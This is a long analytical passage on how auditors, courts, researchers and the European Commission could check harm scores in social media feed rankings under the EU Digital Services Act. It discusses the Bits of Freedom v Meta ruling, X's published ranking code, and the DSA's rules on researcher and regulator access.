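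The gaps remained in 2025, and at X they grew. It is less clear whether auditors also tested algorithms more thoroughly, because the comparisons by Holznagel, Chapman, and Solarova and colleagues all concern the 2024 reports, and Albert warned in December 2025 that a proper evaluation of the new ones would take time. Google kept EY as its auditor (Google, 2025), so no new firm brought a different approach to its audit.

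The third round covers 2025–26, and its reports are due around the end of 2026 if platforms keep to the same timetable. Compact expected its scope to grow, with auditors checking for the first time whether platforms that signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation had kept their commitments. Auditors might also measure platforms against the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Platforms would then have to follow the guidelines or explain why they had not, which would give auditors a benchmark that the platforms did not write.

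### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor examining a harm score could test all three claims under the existing rules. The regulation's definition of a test includes experiments, and the platform must provide the staff and systems needed to run them. The table lists what would be most useful.

| Claim | Documents and data | Code to inspect | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Codebook, prompts, labelled posts, and every model and prompt the platform tried | The link between the live feed and the validated model | Have independent people label new posts in each language; swap party names and rescore |
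| Deployment | λ, the scales of E and H, exceptions, and a dated record of changes | The path from the harm score to the final order | Recompute real feeds from logs on dates the auditor picks; change λ in a test environment |
| Effect | The experiment plan, group assignments and survey answers | The rule that decides which users get which ranking | Reanalyse the holdout data; run a new holdout if the old one is inadequate |

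For checking the deployment claim, this access is far better than anything outsiders have. Recomputing several hundred feeds chosen at random from across the year would solve much of the problem KPMG had at TikTok, because the sample would cover the changes. The platform would have to keep the logs needed for this, so the auditor would need to agree on them with the platform before the audit period began.

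The auditor could also compare the results with what the platform tells the public. Article 10 requires auditors to check that the information a platform must publish has no material errors or misleading omissions. If a platform stated in its terms that it demotes hostile posts, but λ was too small to demote most of them, the auditor would have good grounds for a negative conclusion on Article 27.

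The effect claim is harder to audit because time is short. FTI's audit of X lasted a little over five months and covered dozens of duties. FTI described one of its ten team members as a machine-learning expert. A team like that could reanalyse an experiment the platform had already run, but would struggle to design and complete a six-month holdout of its own. The before-and-after comparison in Article 14 is quicker, but it cannot rule out other causes.

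Auditors would also need larger samples. For frequent events, EY checked as few as 25 cases when it had other evidence, and could raise the number to 60 when it relied on a single source. If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance that a random sample contains no failures is about 28% with 25 cases and 5% with 60. Those samples may be adequate for checking whether staff answered requests on time, but not for finding rarer events. At the 1% rate assumed earlier for posts that support undemocratic practices, a random sample of 60 posts has about a 55% chance of containing none.

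### What a positive conclusion would mean

The examples below are invented and assume that the platform sets the benchmark and the auditor accepts it. The first two use the 95% and 5% thresholds that EY applied to YouTube.

| The platform's benchmark | What a positive conclusion would establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The feed uses the harm score at least 95% of the time | The score was part of the ranking | λ may be too small to change the order of most posts |
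| The score misclassifies no more than 5% of posts | The score usually agrees with the labels | It may miss every post that supports undemocratic practices |
| The average harm score of the top 20 posts falls by 10% | The feed shows fewer posts that the model rates as harmful | Users may be as hostile as before, and many demoted posts may be harmless |

The second benchmark is easy to meet when the harm is rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a model that labels every post harmless is wrong only 1% of the time. The error rate alone would not reveal that such a model is useless, but a careful auditor could still object because EY's threshold also allows for "other material qualitative variance".

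An auditor who thought a benchmark was too weak might say so only in a comment and still give a positive conclusion. If a platform launched a harm score near the end of the audit period, it might not need a benchmark for the score's effect. An auditor following EY's approach to YouTube could mark effectiveness as not applicable and still give a positive conclusion on Article 35. The platform could then tell the Commission that it had passed its audit before anyone had measured whether users were less hostile.

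A positive conclusion would still make it less likely that the platform had invented the harm score or switched it off for most of the year. The report might also reveal the benchmark, as EY's did with Facebook's 72-hour benchmark, and journalists and researchers could then argue about whether it was strict enough. But platforms can redact such details. TikTok, for example, withheld its definition of "directly and easily accessible" feed options.

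### Proposals for better criteria

Holznagel proposes that auditors interpret the law themselves and explain their reasoning. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as courts do, but he thinks this would help to work out what the Act requires. Chapman would rather have common definitions and a minimum standard of evidence. His definition of "main parameters" would cover the data that goes into a recommender system, the values it predicts and the weights it assigns to them. For a harm score, that would include λ.

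Common definitions would make platforms easier to compare. Solarova and colleagues also want standard measures, but warn that rigid ones could fall behind as the algorithms change. They recommend adding tests with simulated users, which can run for weeks and do not depend on documents from the platform.

Another option is a risk-scenario audit, which starts from a specific way in which a platform could cause harm instead of from the platform's controls. Solarova and colleagues describe four steps, which might look like this for a harm score:

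1. **Planning.** The auditor identifies the relevant systems and consults people likely to be affected, such as local politicians, election monitors and minority groups.
2. **Defining the scenario.** In the two weeks before a Polish election, the feed repeatedly shows politically active users posts that insult one party's voters.
3. **Developing measurements.** The auditor decides to count such posts among the first 50 that each user sees, using human labels as well as the harm score, and sets an acceptable limit for each party.
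4. **Evaluating.** The auditor compares the results with those limits and with a holdout group whose feed does not use the score.

This would be a far better test than checking that a harm score exists, because it sets the standard before the results are known and focuses on what users see. The auditor could also cover freedom of expression by including a scenario in which the score demotes legitimate criticism of a government. Solarova and colleagues object that the method still relies on code reviews, documents and interface tests, which may miss how people and algorithms influence each other. The holdout in this example would help detect this influence, but only if the platform had started it early enough.

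The Commission could solve part of the benchmark problem without changing the Act. It could set out in guidelines how a platform should validate a harm score, which error rates it should report and what evidence of an effect it should provide. The guidelines would not bind platforms, but auditors could use them to challenge a weak benchmark. Under Article 10, Commission guidance that points to a risk can also give an auditor reasonable doubts, and the auditor would then have to test the algorithm.

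## Bits of Freedom v Meta and the feed without profiling

In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to a profiled feed after they had chosen a different one. EY had not criticised this fault in its audit of Facebook. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case. It depended on whether an app keeps a user's setting, which anyone with a phone can check without access to model internals.

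A harm score is much harder to check, and the feed without profiling may be of limited help. A platform could use its score in that feed too, if the law allows it. Researchers could also use the people who choose that feed as a control group, but they would learn less from the comparison than they might expect.

### The right to choose a feed and keep it

Article 38 of the DSA requires an app such as Instagram to offer an option without profiling for its main feed, its short videos (Reels) and the comments under posts, because the app ranks each of them separately.

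The Act doesn't prescribe how the non-profiling option should order posts. Meta offers a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows. A list of the most popular posts in the country could also qualify, since it would be the same for everyone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, gave a similar example in draft guidelines of an online shop that makes recommendations without using any personal data by showing every visitor its bestselling products first.

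Article 38 guarantees users a feed option without profiling. Where a platform has several ranking options, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change their preferred one at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Article 25 more generally bans "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

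### What the Dutch courts ordered

Bits of Freedom first went to the regulator, joining other European groups in a complaint to Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). It also asked Meta to respect users' choice of feed. When Meta refused and talks failed, the group started summary proceedings, a fast Dutch procedure for provisional orders. The Netherlands was due to elect a new parliament on 29 October.

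Meta already had a chronological option, but the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user closed them or moved to another section. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October that this broke Articles 27(3) and 38. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning at length. The court reasoned that a user who opens another section has not deliberately chosen to go back to profiling. It also considered it contrary to Article 25 to make people choose again and again, because this leads to "choice fatigue". The court linked the choice of feed to the freedom to gather information, and so to elections.

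The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes:

- keep a user's choice of feed when the user moves between sections or closes and reopens the app or website
- make the non-profiling option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's home page in the Android app, in Instagram's Reels section, and on Facebook's home page and in its Reels section

Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

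Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri points out that these arguments are hard to reconcile, since an order that lapsed in October would have expired long before Meta was ready to comply. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Dutch voters therefore did not have the lasting choice that Bits of Freedom had wanted for the election. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about 14 weeks after the ruling and much sooner than it had estimated. Technical faults delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users.

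The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) gave its judgment on 10 March. By then Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act. It did so one working day before the hearing, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), an article Bits of Freedom wrote for the European digital rights network. Meta still argued that the case was not urgent and that two weeks had been too short. The court held that the case was still urgent after the election, because a continuing breach would affect people's freedom to gather information at any time.

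The judges also doubled the cap on the penalty to €10 million, since €5 million was too weak an incentive for a company with Meta's resources. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new cap after 100 days instead of 50.

Bits of Freedom won only part of its case. The Court of Appeal rejected its argument that the small arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make it clear enough that there was another feed. The court thought most people would recognise the arrow as a menu. It also declined to consider the complaint that the non-profiling feed lacks useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. A platform could therefore keep a user's choice of feed, as ordered, and still make that feed unpleasant to use.

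Bits of Freedom reported on 21 May 2026 that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not re-examine the facts. In July, Fabbri described the court's ruling as pending. Meta has also announced full proceedings in which it will contest the breach itself, so the finding against it remains provisional. Both judgments apply only in the Netherlands, and EDRi reported in March that users elsewhere in the EU did not have the same choice.

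Meta objected that the issue belongs to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri rejects this objection on legal grounds, since private parties may enforce the DSA in court, but notes that the Commission has still not explained what Article 27(3) requires. The Dutch case shows that a small organisation can enforce part of the DSA within months. It could do so because the breach was visible on the screen, which a badly chosen λ would not be.

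### Amazon's challenge to Article 38

Amazon objected to Article 38 itself. It asked the General Court (2025) to annul the Commission's designation of its online store as a VLOP. It argued, among other things, that a feed without profiling would make it harder for customers to find products they wanted and would restrict Amazon's freedom to present its offers.

The court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It reasoned that the option cannot harm customers, because those who dislike the results can switch back to profiled recommendations. It agreed that Article 38 restricts a platform's freedom of expression, but found that consumer protection justifies the restriction. The judges relied partly on the wide discretion that lawmakers have in commercial matters, so their reasoning might not fully apply to a political feed.

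The court observed in its judgment that Article 38 does not limit how a platform presents products within a non-profiling option. If the same is true of posts, they do not have to be in chronological order, and a platform may rank them by quality, popularity or anything else that does not involve profiling. It could therefore use a harm score, provided the score does not involve profiling.

### Whether scoring a post profiles its author

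A platform could add a harm score, which rates the post and not its reader, to a chronological feed by treating hostile posts as older than they are:

T = t − κH

Here t is the time of publication, and κ (kappa) is the number of hours the feed subtracts from t for a post with the maximum harm score. The feed shows posts with the latest T first. If κ is 8, the feed ranks post A from the earlier ranking example, which has an H of 0.75, as if it were six hours older. It ranks post B, which has an H of 0.0625, as if it were half an hour older. Everyone who follows both accounts sees the two posts in the same order.

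But a post is also its author's personal data, at least if the author is identifiable, and a hostile political post will often reveal the author's political opinions. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, defines profiling to include evaluating "certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as interests, behaviour or reliability, but does not require that person to be the one viewing the feed. The answer therefore depends partly on whether Article 38 is meant to exclude profiling of authors as well as viewers.

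| What the ranking uses | If Article 38 protects only the viewer | If it protects anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the post | Not profiling | Arguable |
| The average harm score of the author's earlier posts | Not profiling | Profiling |
| How long the viewer has spent on hostile posts | Profiling | Profiling |
| E, the engagement predicted for this viewer | Profiling | Profiling |

The literal text supports the wider reading, since Article 38 adopts the GDPR definition of profiling without limiting it to viewers. The Stanford score also comes close to evaluating people, because its eight variables are attitudes that people hold. For example, a model that classifies a post as expressing support for partisan violence is nearly classifying its author as a supporter of it.

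Still, a platform can rate a text without evaluating its author, who may be joking or may be an employee writing for a politician. The platform learns very little about the author if it uses the score to place one post and never links it to the author's other posts. Averaging the scores of everything the author wrote last year, however, does evaluate the author's behaviour.

The data protection authorities' guidance favours the narrower reading. In the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September, the EDPB (2026) tells platforms not to collect and process personal data "to profile the user" while the non-profiling option is active. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) explains that users should not be profiled for recommendations while they are using that option. Authors are users too, but they are not using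 the option when somebody else reads their posts with it on. The General Court likewise described Article 38 as giving people products selected without relying on "their personal data", meaning the data of the people who receive the recommendations. The court's wording is only modest support, because nobody had asked the court about authors.

By contrast, the EDPB (2025) says in a factsheet that the option should not track "individuals' behaviours or personal data", which could include the people who write posts. Taken literally, this would rule out even Meta's chronological feed, which needs data on which accounts the viewer follows and who wrote each post.

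The narrower reading also makes better practical sense. Under the wider one, a platform could not use a person's record of posting scams to demote their new posts in the non-profiling feed. People who chose that feed for more control over their data would get weaker protection against fraud, and nothing in Article 38 suggests that this was the aim. A harm score based only on the text of each post is therefore probably allowed. A cautious platform would remove the author's name before scoring and not keep a running total for each author.

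TikTok's dispersion measure would be harder to defend in a non-profiling feed, because it depends on what the viewer has already watched. The number of videos about sadness someone has seen reveals a good deal about that person, particularly if they chose the videos, even if TikTok could argue that counting recent videos on a theme does not amount to evaluating the viewer.

A score that satisfies Article 38 must also comply with the GDPR, in both the profiled and the non-profiled feed. The GDPR gives political opinions special protection. In its draft, the EDPB noted that this protection may extend to opinions a company infers, even if the inference is wrong or unintended. A platform that wrongly scored a calm post as hostile to a political party could therefore still be processing sensitive data about the post's author. The GDPR makes an exception for data that people have manifestly made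 public, which probably covers the public post itself, but it is less clear that it covers a rating the author has never seen.

During the consultation, one respondent warned that strict rules on sensitive data could make harmful content harder to remove. The EDPB responded to concerns about automated moderation by recognising, in the guidelines' section on reports of illegal content, that content moderation is a matter of substantial public interest. It is uncertain whether the same reasoning would cover a score that demotes lawful political posts.

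Using the harm score in the "Latest" feed could also mislead users, who expect the newest posts first, because some posts would be ranked as if they were six hours older. If the platform used the score in both feeds, no user could avoid it. The platform would at least have to disclose the score as one of the feed's main parameters under Article 27. It would be better to offer the chronological feed with and without the score, which would take little work and would respect the control over information that the Dutch court was trying to protect.

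### Why the two feeds are a poor comparison

If the platform used a harm score only in its profiled feed, researchers could count the harmful posts in both feeds and attribute the difference to the score. In the invented figures below, all harmful posts are political.

| | Profiled feed | Non-profiling feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 32% | 20% |
| Harmful posts | 12% | 9% |
| Harmful posts as a share of political posts | 37.5% | 45% |

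A critic would correctly say that the profiled feed contains a third more harm than the feed without profiling, and the platform would correctly reply that political posts in the profiled feed are less likely to be harmful. The profiled feed has more harm overall because it contains more political posts. If only 20% of its posts were political and 37.5% of those were still harmful, 7.5% of all its posts would be harmful, fewer than in the feed without profiling.

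Neither figure measures the effect of the harm score. Without the score, the share of harmful posts in the profiled feed might be 16%, in which case the score removes a quarter of them, or it might still be 12%, in which case the score has no effect. The table would be the same either way. Telling the two cases apart would require a holdout within the profiled feed, where some users' feeds are ranked without the score.

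Real feeds differ in many ways besides any harm score. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each of the two feeds. The table gives the averages for 2023.

| | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 50.2% | 46.5% |
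| Posts from political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Posts from news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Average likes per post | 13,212 | 2,781 |

The chronological feed had more than twice the share of news that the algorithmic feed had, largely because it shows posts only from accounts the user follows, while the algorithmic feed adds posts from strangers. If one feed has a lower rate of hostility, the cause could be the choice of sources, the order of posts or a harm score. On Facebook and Instagram, the difference in functions that Bits of Freedom complained about could also affect how long people stay and what they see.

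The users of the two feeds also differ. Before the study, 76% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Those who used the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%). They also used X more often, and more of them used it for hard news. If they were less hostile to the other party, these differences might explain it, even if the feed had no effect.

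The mix of people in each feed could also change if platforms followed the EDPB's guidelines, which tell them to present both options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling. Meta objected to the draft guidelines, arguing that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation. If equal presentation became normal, many people who had never looked for the non-profiling feed would probably choose it. The average hostility of that feed's users could then rise or fall without any change to either ranking.

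The extension recorded both feeds for the same person, so differences between users don't affect the comparison. The remaining differences are in the feeds' sources and order. The recordings show what people see but not how it affects them.

### Experiments with chronological feeds

Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning people to feeds. The best-known early example is a study of Facebook and Instagram that academics conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. As Gauthier and colleagues summarise it, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one lowered engagement and substantially changed how much political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

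That result seemed to suggest that feed algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might just fail to undo its earlier effects. They could work without X's cooperation because X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Some in each group had to switch, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

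The table shows the effects in standard deviations, with p-values in brackets.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (.014) | −0.06 (.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (.016) | +0.04 (.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (.026) | 0.00 (.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (.007) | +0.01 (.773) |
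| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (.824) | 0.00 (.883) |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back. The researchers think the effect lasted because people had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and went on seeing those activists' posts in the chronological feed. A comparison of chronological feeds after the experiment supports this. Among people who had started on the chronological setting, the share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher for those who had been moved to the algorithm than for those who had stayed.

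The explanation is uncertain because people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm for reasons the survey did not capture, such as a stronger wish for control. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, so the effects of actually using it could be somewhat larger than those in the table.

The last row of the table matters most for a harm score. Seven weeks in a different feed did not change hostility between parties, even though Piccardi and colleagues changed it in one week by moving hostile posts. The two experiments took place a year apart with different participants, but their results suggest that swapping whole feeds is a poor substitute for changing the part of the ranking that the score controls. But on the Stanford team's mock site, a chronological feed reduced hostility about as much as downranking did, so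 even the direction of a chronological feed's effect on hostility is hard to predict from one setting to another.

The followed accounts also make it harder to use the non-profiling feed as a control. Suppose a harm score in the profiled feed leads people to follow fewer hostile accounts. They will then see fewer hostile posts when they switch to the chronological feed too. Because the score would have improved both feeds, the difference between them would understate its benefit.

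The effect of a chronological feed can also depend on when it is measured. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model of retweeting to simulate such a feed. On average users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts, but engagement increased in about a third of the months. The simulation did not measure hostility. If the feed's effect on hostility also changes direction between months, a platform that compared its feeds for only one month could get the opposite of the next month's result.

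### What the Dutch feeds make possible

The Amsterdam order made it easier for outsiders to run an experiment like the one on X. Before January 2026, Instagram would have switched a volunteer from the chronological feed back to the profiled one after they closed the app. Now Dutch volunteers can set a feed once and keep it for weeks. Without Meta's help, researchers could randomly assign half of them to each feed, pay them to use it, and survey them about other political parties before and after. The election that prompted the case has passed, but researchers could run the experiment around a later one.

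Researchers could also compare Dutch users with users in Belgium before and after January 2026, since Meta had not been ordered to make the same changes in Belgium. Comparing Dutch users with the 4% whose apps changed late may be less reliable, because Meta held that group back over technical faults and they may have had different phones or versions of the app. Either comparison would measure the effect of offering people a lasting choice. That effect could be small if few users take up the choice, a possibility Fabbri leaves open. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

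To measure hostility in its non-profiling feed, a platform would need data on what users saw there. The EDPB's clarification that the ban concerns profiling for recommendations appears to allow this, if the platform has another legal basis and does not later use the data to rank posts.

If a platform put its harm score in the non-profiling feed, outsiders could check the deployment claim far more easily than in the profiled one. They would know which accounts a test user follows and when each post appeared, and there would be no hidden E. Suppose post A, published at noon with an H of 0.75, appears just below a harmless post from 6.30 that morning and just above one from 5.30. The feed has deducted between 5.5 and 6.5 hours, and dividing by 0.75 puts κ between about 7.3 and 8.7. Outsiders would need the platform's harm scores and would have to assume that nothing else had moved the posts,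 but a few hundred such cases would show whether a stated κ of 8 was plausible.

This would not reveal λ in the profiled feed, where the platform could give the same score a different weight or none at all. The option required by Article 38 gives users a choice and researchers a comparison, but it does not test either the measurement claim or the deployment claim for that feed. Randomly assigning people to the two feeds tests whether the profiled ranking as a whole makes them more hostile than a chronological feed does, which is a broader question than the effect claim. A harm score could reduce hostility while the rest of the ranking increased it, and the experiment would measure only the net result.

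## X's published ranking code and the powers to inspect its systems

Outsiders cannot work out λ from the posts a profiled feed displays, so they need model internals to check it. X has published some of these voluntarily. It has released its ranking code in stages since 2023, and in August 2026 it added the values it gives to different reactions. It apparently still withholds the trained model that predicts those reactions. The European Commission can order X to provide access to that model, and in December 2023 it opened an investigation that covers X's recommender system.

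### Four releases of code

X's ranking uses two kinds of weights: reaction weights, which engineers choose for a reply, a like or a report, and model weights, which the neural network learns.

Twitter, as X was then called, first released its ranking code on 31 March 2023. X's list of the published components includes the main ranker, models for detecting abusive content, and filters that can hide a post or lower its rank. Twitter withheld the model weights, the training data, the code for recommending ads, and any code that it thought would endanger users or help bad actors. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic.

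On 20 January 2026 X published a new ranker based on the design of Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised to repeat the exercise every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), but the next major update came more than 16 weeks later, on 15 May. X described the example code in *x-algorithm/phoenix* (2026) as "representative of the model used internally", a weaker claim than that it is the same model. According to Dataconomy, X also withheld the reaction weights, an important part of the 2023 release, for "security reasons". Researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that the code lacked the transparency they needed to understand how X works.

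The May update added a small trained model that anyone can run, described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). It also added Grox, a system that classifies posts, for example to detect spam or enforce X's rules. But the software developer Roberg found that the main ranking code would not compile (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, 2026). The code referred to more than sixty settings, such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT and REPORT_WEIGHT, and the file containing their values was missing.

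X filled much of that gap on 13 August, when it published the reaction weights again, along with more of its filters and model settings. Bell (2026) covered the release that day in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their*. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the published code is 10 to 15 times its earlier size.

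*What's missing* (2026), a guide to the code, gives the best available list of what X still withholds, though it deserves some caution because it is anonymous. The list includes the live model weights, the prompts that Grox uses, some of the safety rules, and several severity cut-offs, which X had replaced with 9.99. The prompts and cut-offs would be serious omissions for a harm score. If X used Grox to score posts for hostility, an outsider could read the code that calls the classifier without learning how X defines hostility or how hostile a post must be before the feed demotes it. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, published their definitions and prompts.

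### Why the code does not reveal the objective

The May version of X's published code still ranks posts by a weighted sum of 15 predicted reactions, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking, muting and reporting. The formula has no term for hostility between parties. The negative weights are a poor substitute because the penalty depends on how likely each reader is to react that way, and a partisan who enjoys an insult aimed at the other side is unlikely to report it.

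This formula shows how X combines its predictions but not why a post gets a high prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made this point about the first release, explaining that Twitter's models had learned how to rank posts from past engagement rather than from explicit rules in the code. The point applies even more strongly now that, according to xAI, the new model uses no hand-engineered features (facts about a post or user that engineers pick out as relevant) and learns what is relevant from each user's history.

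A simple example uses invented predictions and X's August reply weight of 5.0, ignoring all other reactions. Its two versions of the model run identical code, but X trained the second on a month in which people replied less to hostile posts.

| | Chance of a reply, version 1 | Score | Chance of a reply, version 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile post | 4% | 0.20 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Calm post | 3% | 0.15 | 3% | 0.15 |

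The hostile post ranks first in version 1 and second in version 2, and nobody reading the code could tell which version was live.

Engineers could also hide a harm penalty in the model weights. Suppose they train a network to predict an engagement score y from information x about the post and its reader, by minimising the average squared error. The best possible prediction is the average y for that x, which is the E of the earlier formulas. If they subtract λH from every y before training, the best prediction becomes

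E(x) − λH(x)

The live code would sort posts by the network's output and contain neither H nor λ, even though the feed penalised harm. The same method could hide a bonus for one party's posts. Faking a harm penalty is even easier, because the published code can include a line that subtracts λH while a private settings file sets λ to zero.

Commenting on the January release in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann said that earlier versions had directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts, whereas a bias in the new system would be in the trained model. If Musk's posts attract unusually many replies, the model may favour them without being instructed to.

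Someone with access to the trained model could measure such a bias by changing the author's name and comparing the predictions. They would also need the training code and data to find out whether the bias came from users' behaviour or from an engineer's adjustment. X's own staff may not know without running the same tests. John Thickstun, a researcher quoted by Dataconomy, says neural networks are increasingly making decisions in ways that even the engineers who work on them don't understand.

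### Whether X runs what it publishes

Published code supports the deployment claim only if the same code and settings produce the live feed. Musk seemed to accept this in July 2026. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to confirm that the live system matched it. Ten days later, X had not named the reviewers or explained how they would work, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026). Slashdot's summary of TechCrunch's report on the August release mentions no outside check.

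Such a check would have to be repeated, because the settings can change at any time. nisalrenuja (2026), whose website walks through the May code, explains that the live system reads the reaction weights as it runs, so engineers can change them without installing new software. According to the anonymous guide, the published values are a copy that X made on 12 August. They are good evidence of the ranking on that day but weaker evidence of it a month later.

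Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run some of X's systems, including the ranker, outside the company. Running them helps outsiders find errors and see how the order of posts changes with a different reply weight. But without the live model weights, they are testing a different model from the one that ranks their feeds.

The ranker scores each candidate without reference to the others, so an inspector who had the live model could recompute the predictions for a single post without reconstructing the rest of the pool. Reproducing the final order would take more work because X adjusts the scores afterwards, for example to avoid showing too many posts by the same author.

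X is also introducing an "Under the Hood" page where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts. If a thousand supporters of each of several parties volunteered their files, researchers could compare how often X labels each party's supporters. They could not tell whether the labels were justified, because the file gives only totals. A harm score might not appear in the file, since a penalty of λH can lower a post's rank without adding a label.

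### What the Commission has demanded

The Commission does not have to rely on what X chooses to publish. On 17 January 2025 it took three steps in the investigation it had opened in December 2023:

- It asked X for internal documents on its recommender system, and on any recent changes to it, by 15 February.
- It ordered X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of 2025.
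- It requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, which are interfaces that let software retrieve data directly, so that it could study content moderation and how accounts go viral.

The documents could reveal the settings and the reasons for them. The APIs provide posts and engagement figures, which give the Commission a better view of the system's results but do not show how the ranker produced them.

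In January 2026 the European Commission extended the retention order to the end of the year and widened it to cover Grok. It then broadened the investigation, which it announced on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a press release that IT-Online reproduces in part. The Commission said it would examine how X assessed and reduced the systemic risks of its feed ranking, including the move to a ranker based on Grok. A separate new investigation concerns Grok's other functions on X, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people.

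The Commission said it would investigate as a matter of priority and that opening proceedings does not prejudge the result. The only decision against X it announces in these documents dates from December 2025 and concerns other duties. The Commission reported no finding on the ranking in its January announcement or in its July announcement about the December decision, and did not indicate in either whether officials have tested the trained model.

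The retention order matters because a platform that regularly retrains its ranker may not otherwise be able to reproduce an old feed. But an order to keep documents does not necessarily produce a record of individual rankings. To audit a harm score, the Commission could ask for a random sample of feed requests, with every candidate's predictions, harm score and final score. With 1,500 candidates and 20 four-byte numbers for each, one request takes 120 kilobytes. Ten thousand requests a day would take about 440 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Officials could use the sample to check the arithmetic and the stated λ. To let them check the predictions too, X would have to store the model and each user's history as they stood at the time of the request, which takes more space and raises more serious privacy concerns.

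### Who can see what

Article 40(3) is the simplest route for regulators. A platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms if asked by the Commission or the regulator in the country where it is based, which for X is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Regulators then have to verify the company's explanation. Article 40(1) entitles them to the data needed to assess compliance, which can include training data and algorithms, according to the Act's recitals.

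The Commission can also inspect X's premises and systems under Article 69, or order access to its databases and algorithms under Article 72. It can use Article 72 for routine monitoring, without first opening formal proceedings. The table shows what these powers mean for a harm score on X.

| Item | Public | Vetted researchers | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code | Much of it | Can ask for missing parts, with uncertain prospects | Yes |
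| Reaction weights and λ | Reaction weights from August 2026 | Can request | Yes |
| Model weights | Only a small demonstration model | Uncertain | Yes |
| Predictions and harm scores for real posts | No | Can request | Yes |
| Experiment records | No | Can request | Yes |

Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers a right to data for studying systemic risks in the EU or whether a platform's measures against those risks work. The second purpose covers research on a harm score. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. They apply to the national regulator, which decides whether to send the platform a formal request.

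The procedure became usable on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's delegated act on data access came into force. Its recitals give examples of what researchers may ask for, including data on content recommendations and the results of tests of new features. A request for harm scores or for a holdout's results would therefore have good support. A request for model weights would lack such support, because Article 40(4) refers to "data" and the recital that mentions algorithms concerns regulators' access. A researcher could argue that model weights are data too, but a platform would probably contest this.

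The platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide what the research needs. The Act's recitals say that a platform should not refuse necessary data outright because of its commercial interests. The compromise may be a secure system in which researchers can analyse the data but not copy it. For example, they could work there with harm scores for a million posts and take away only the error rates.

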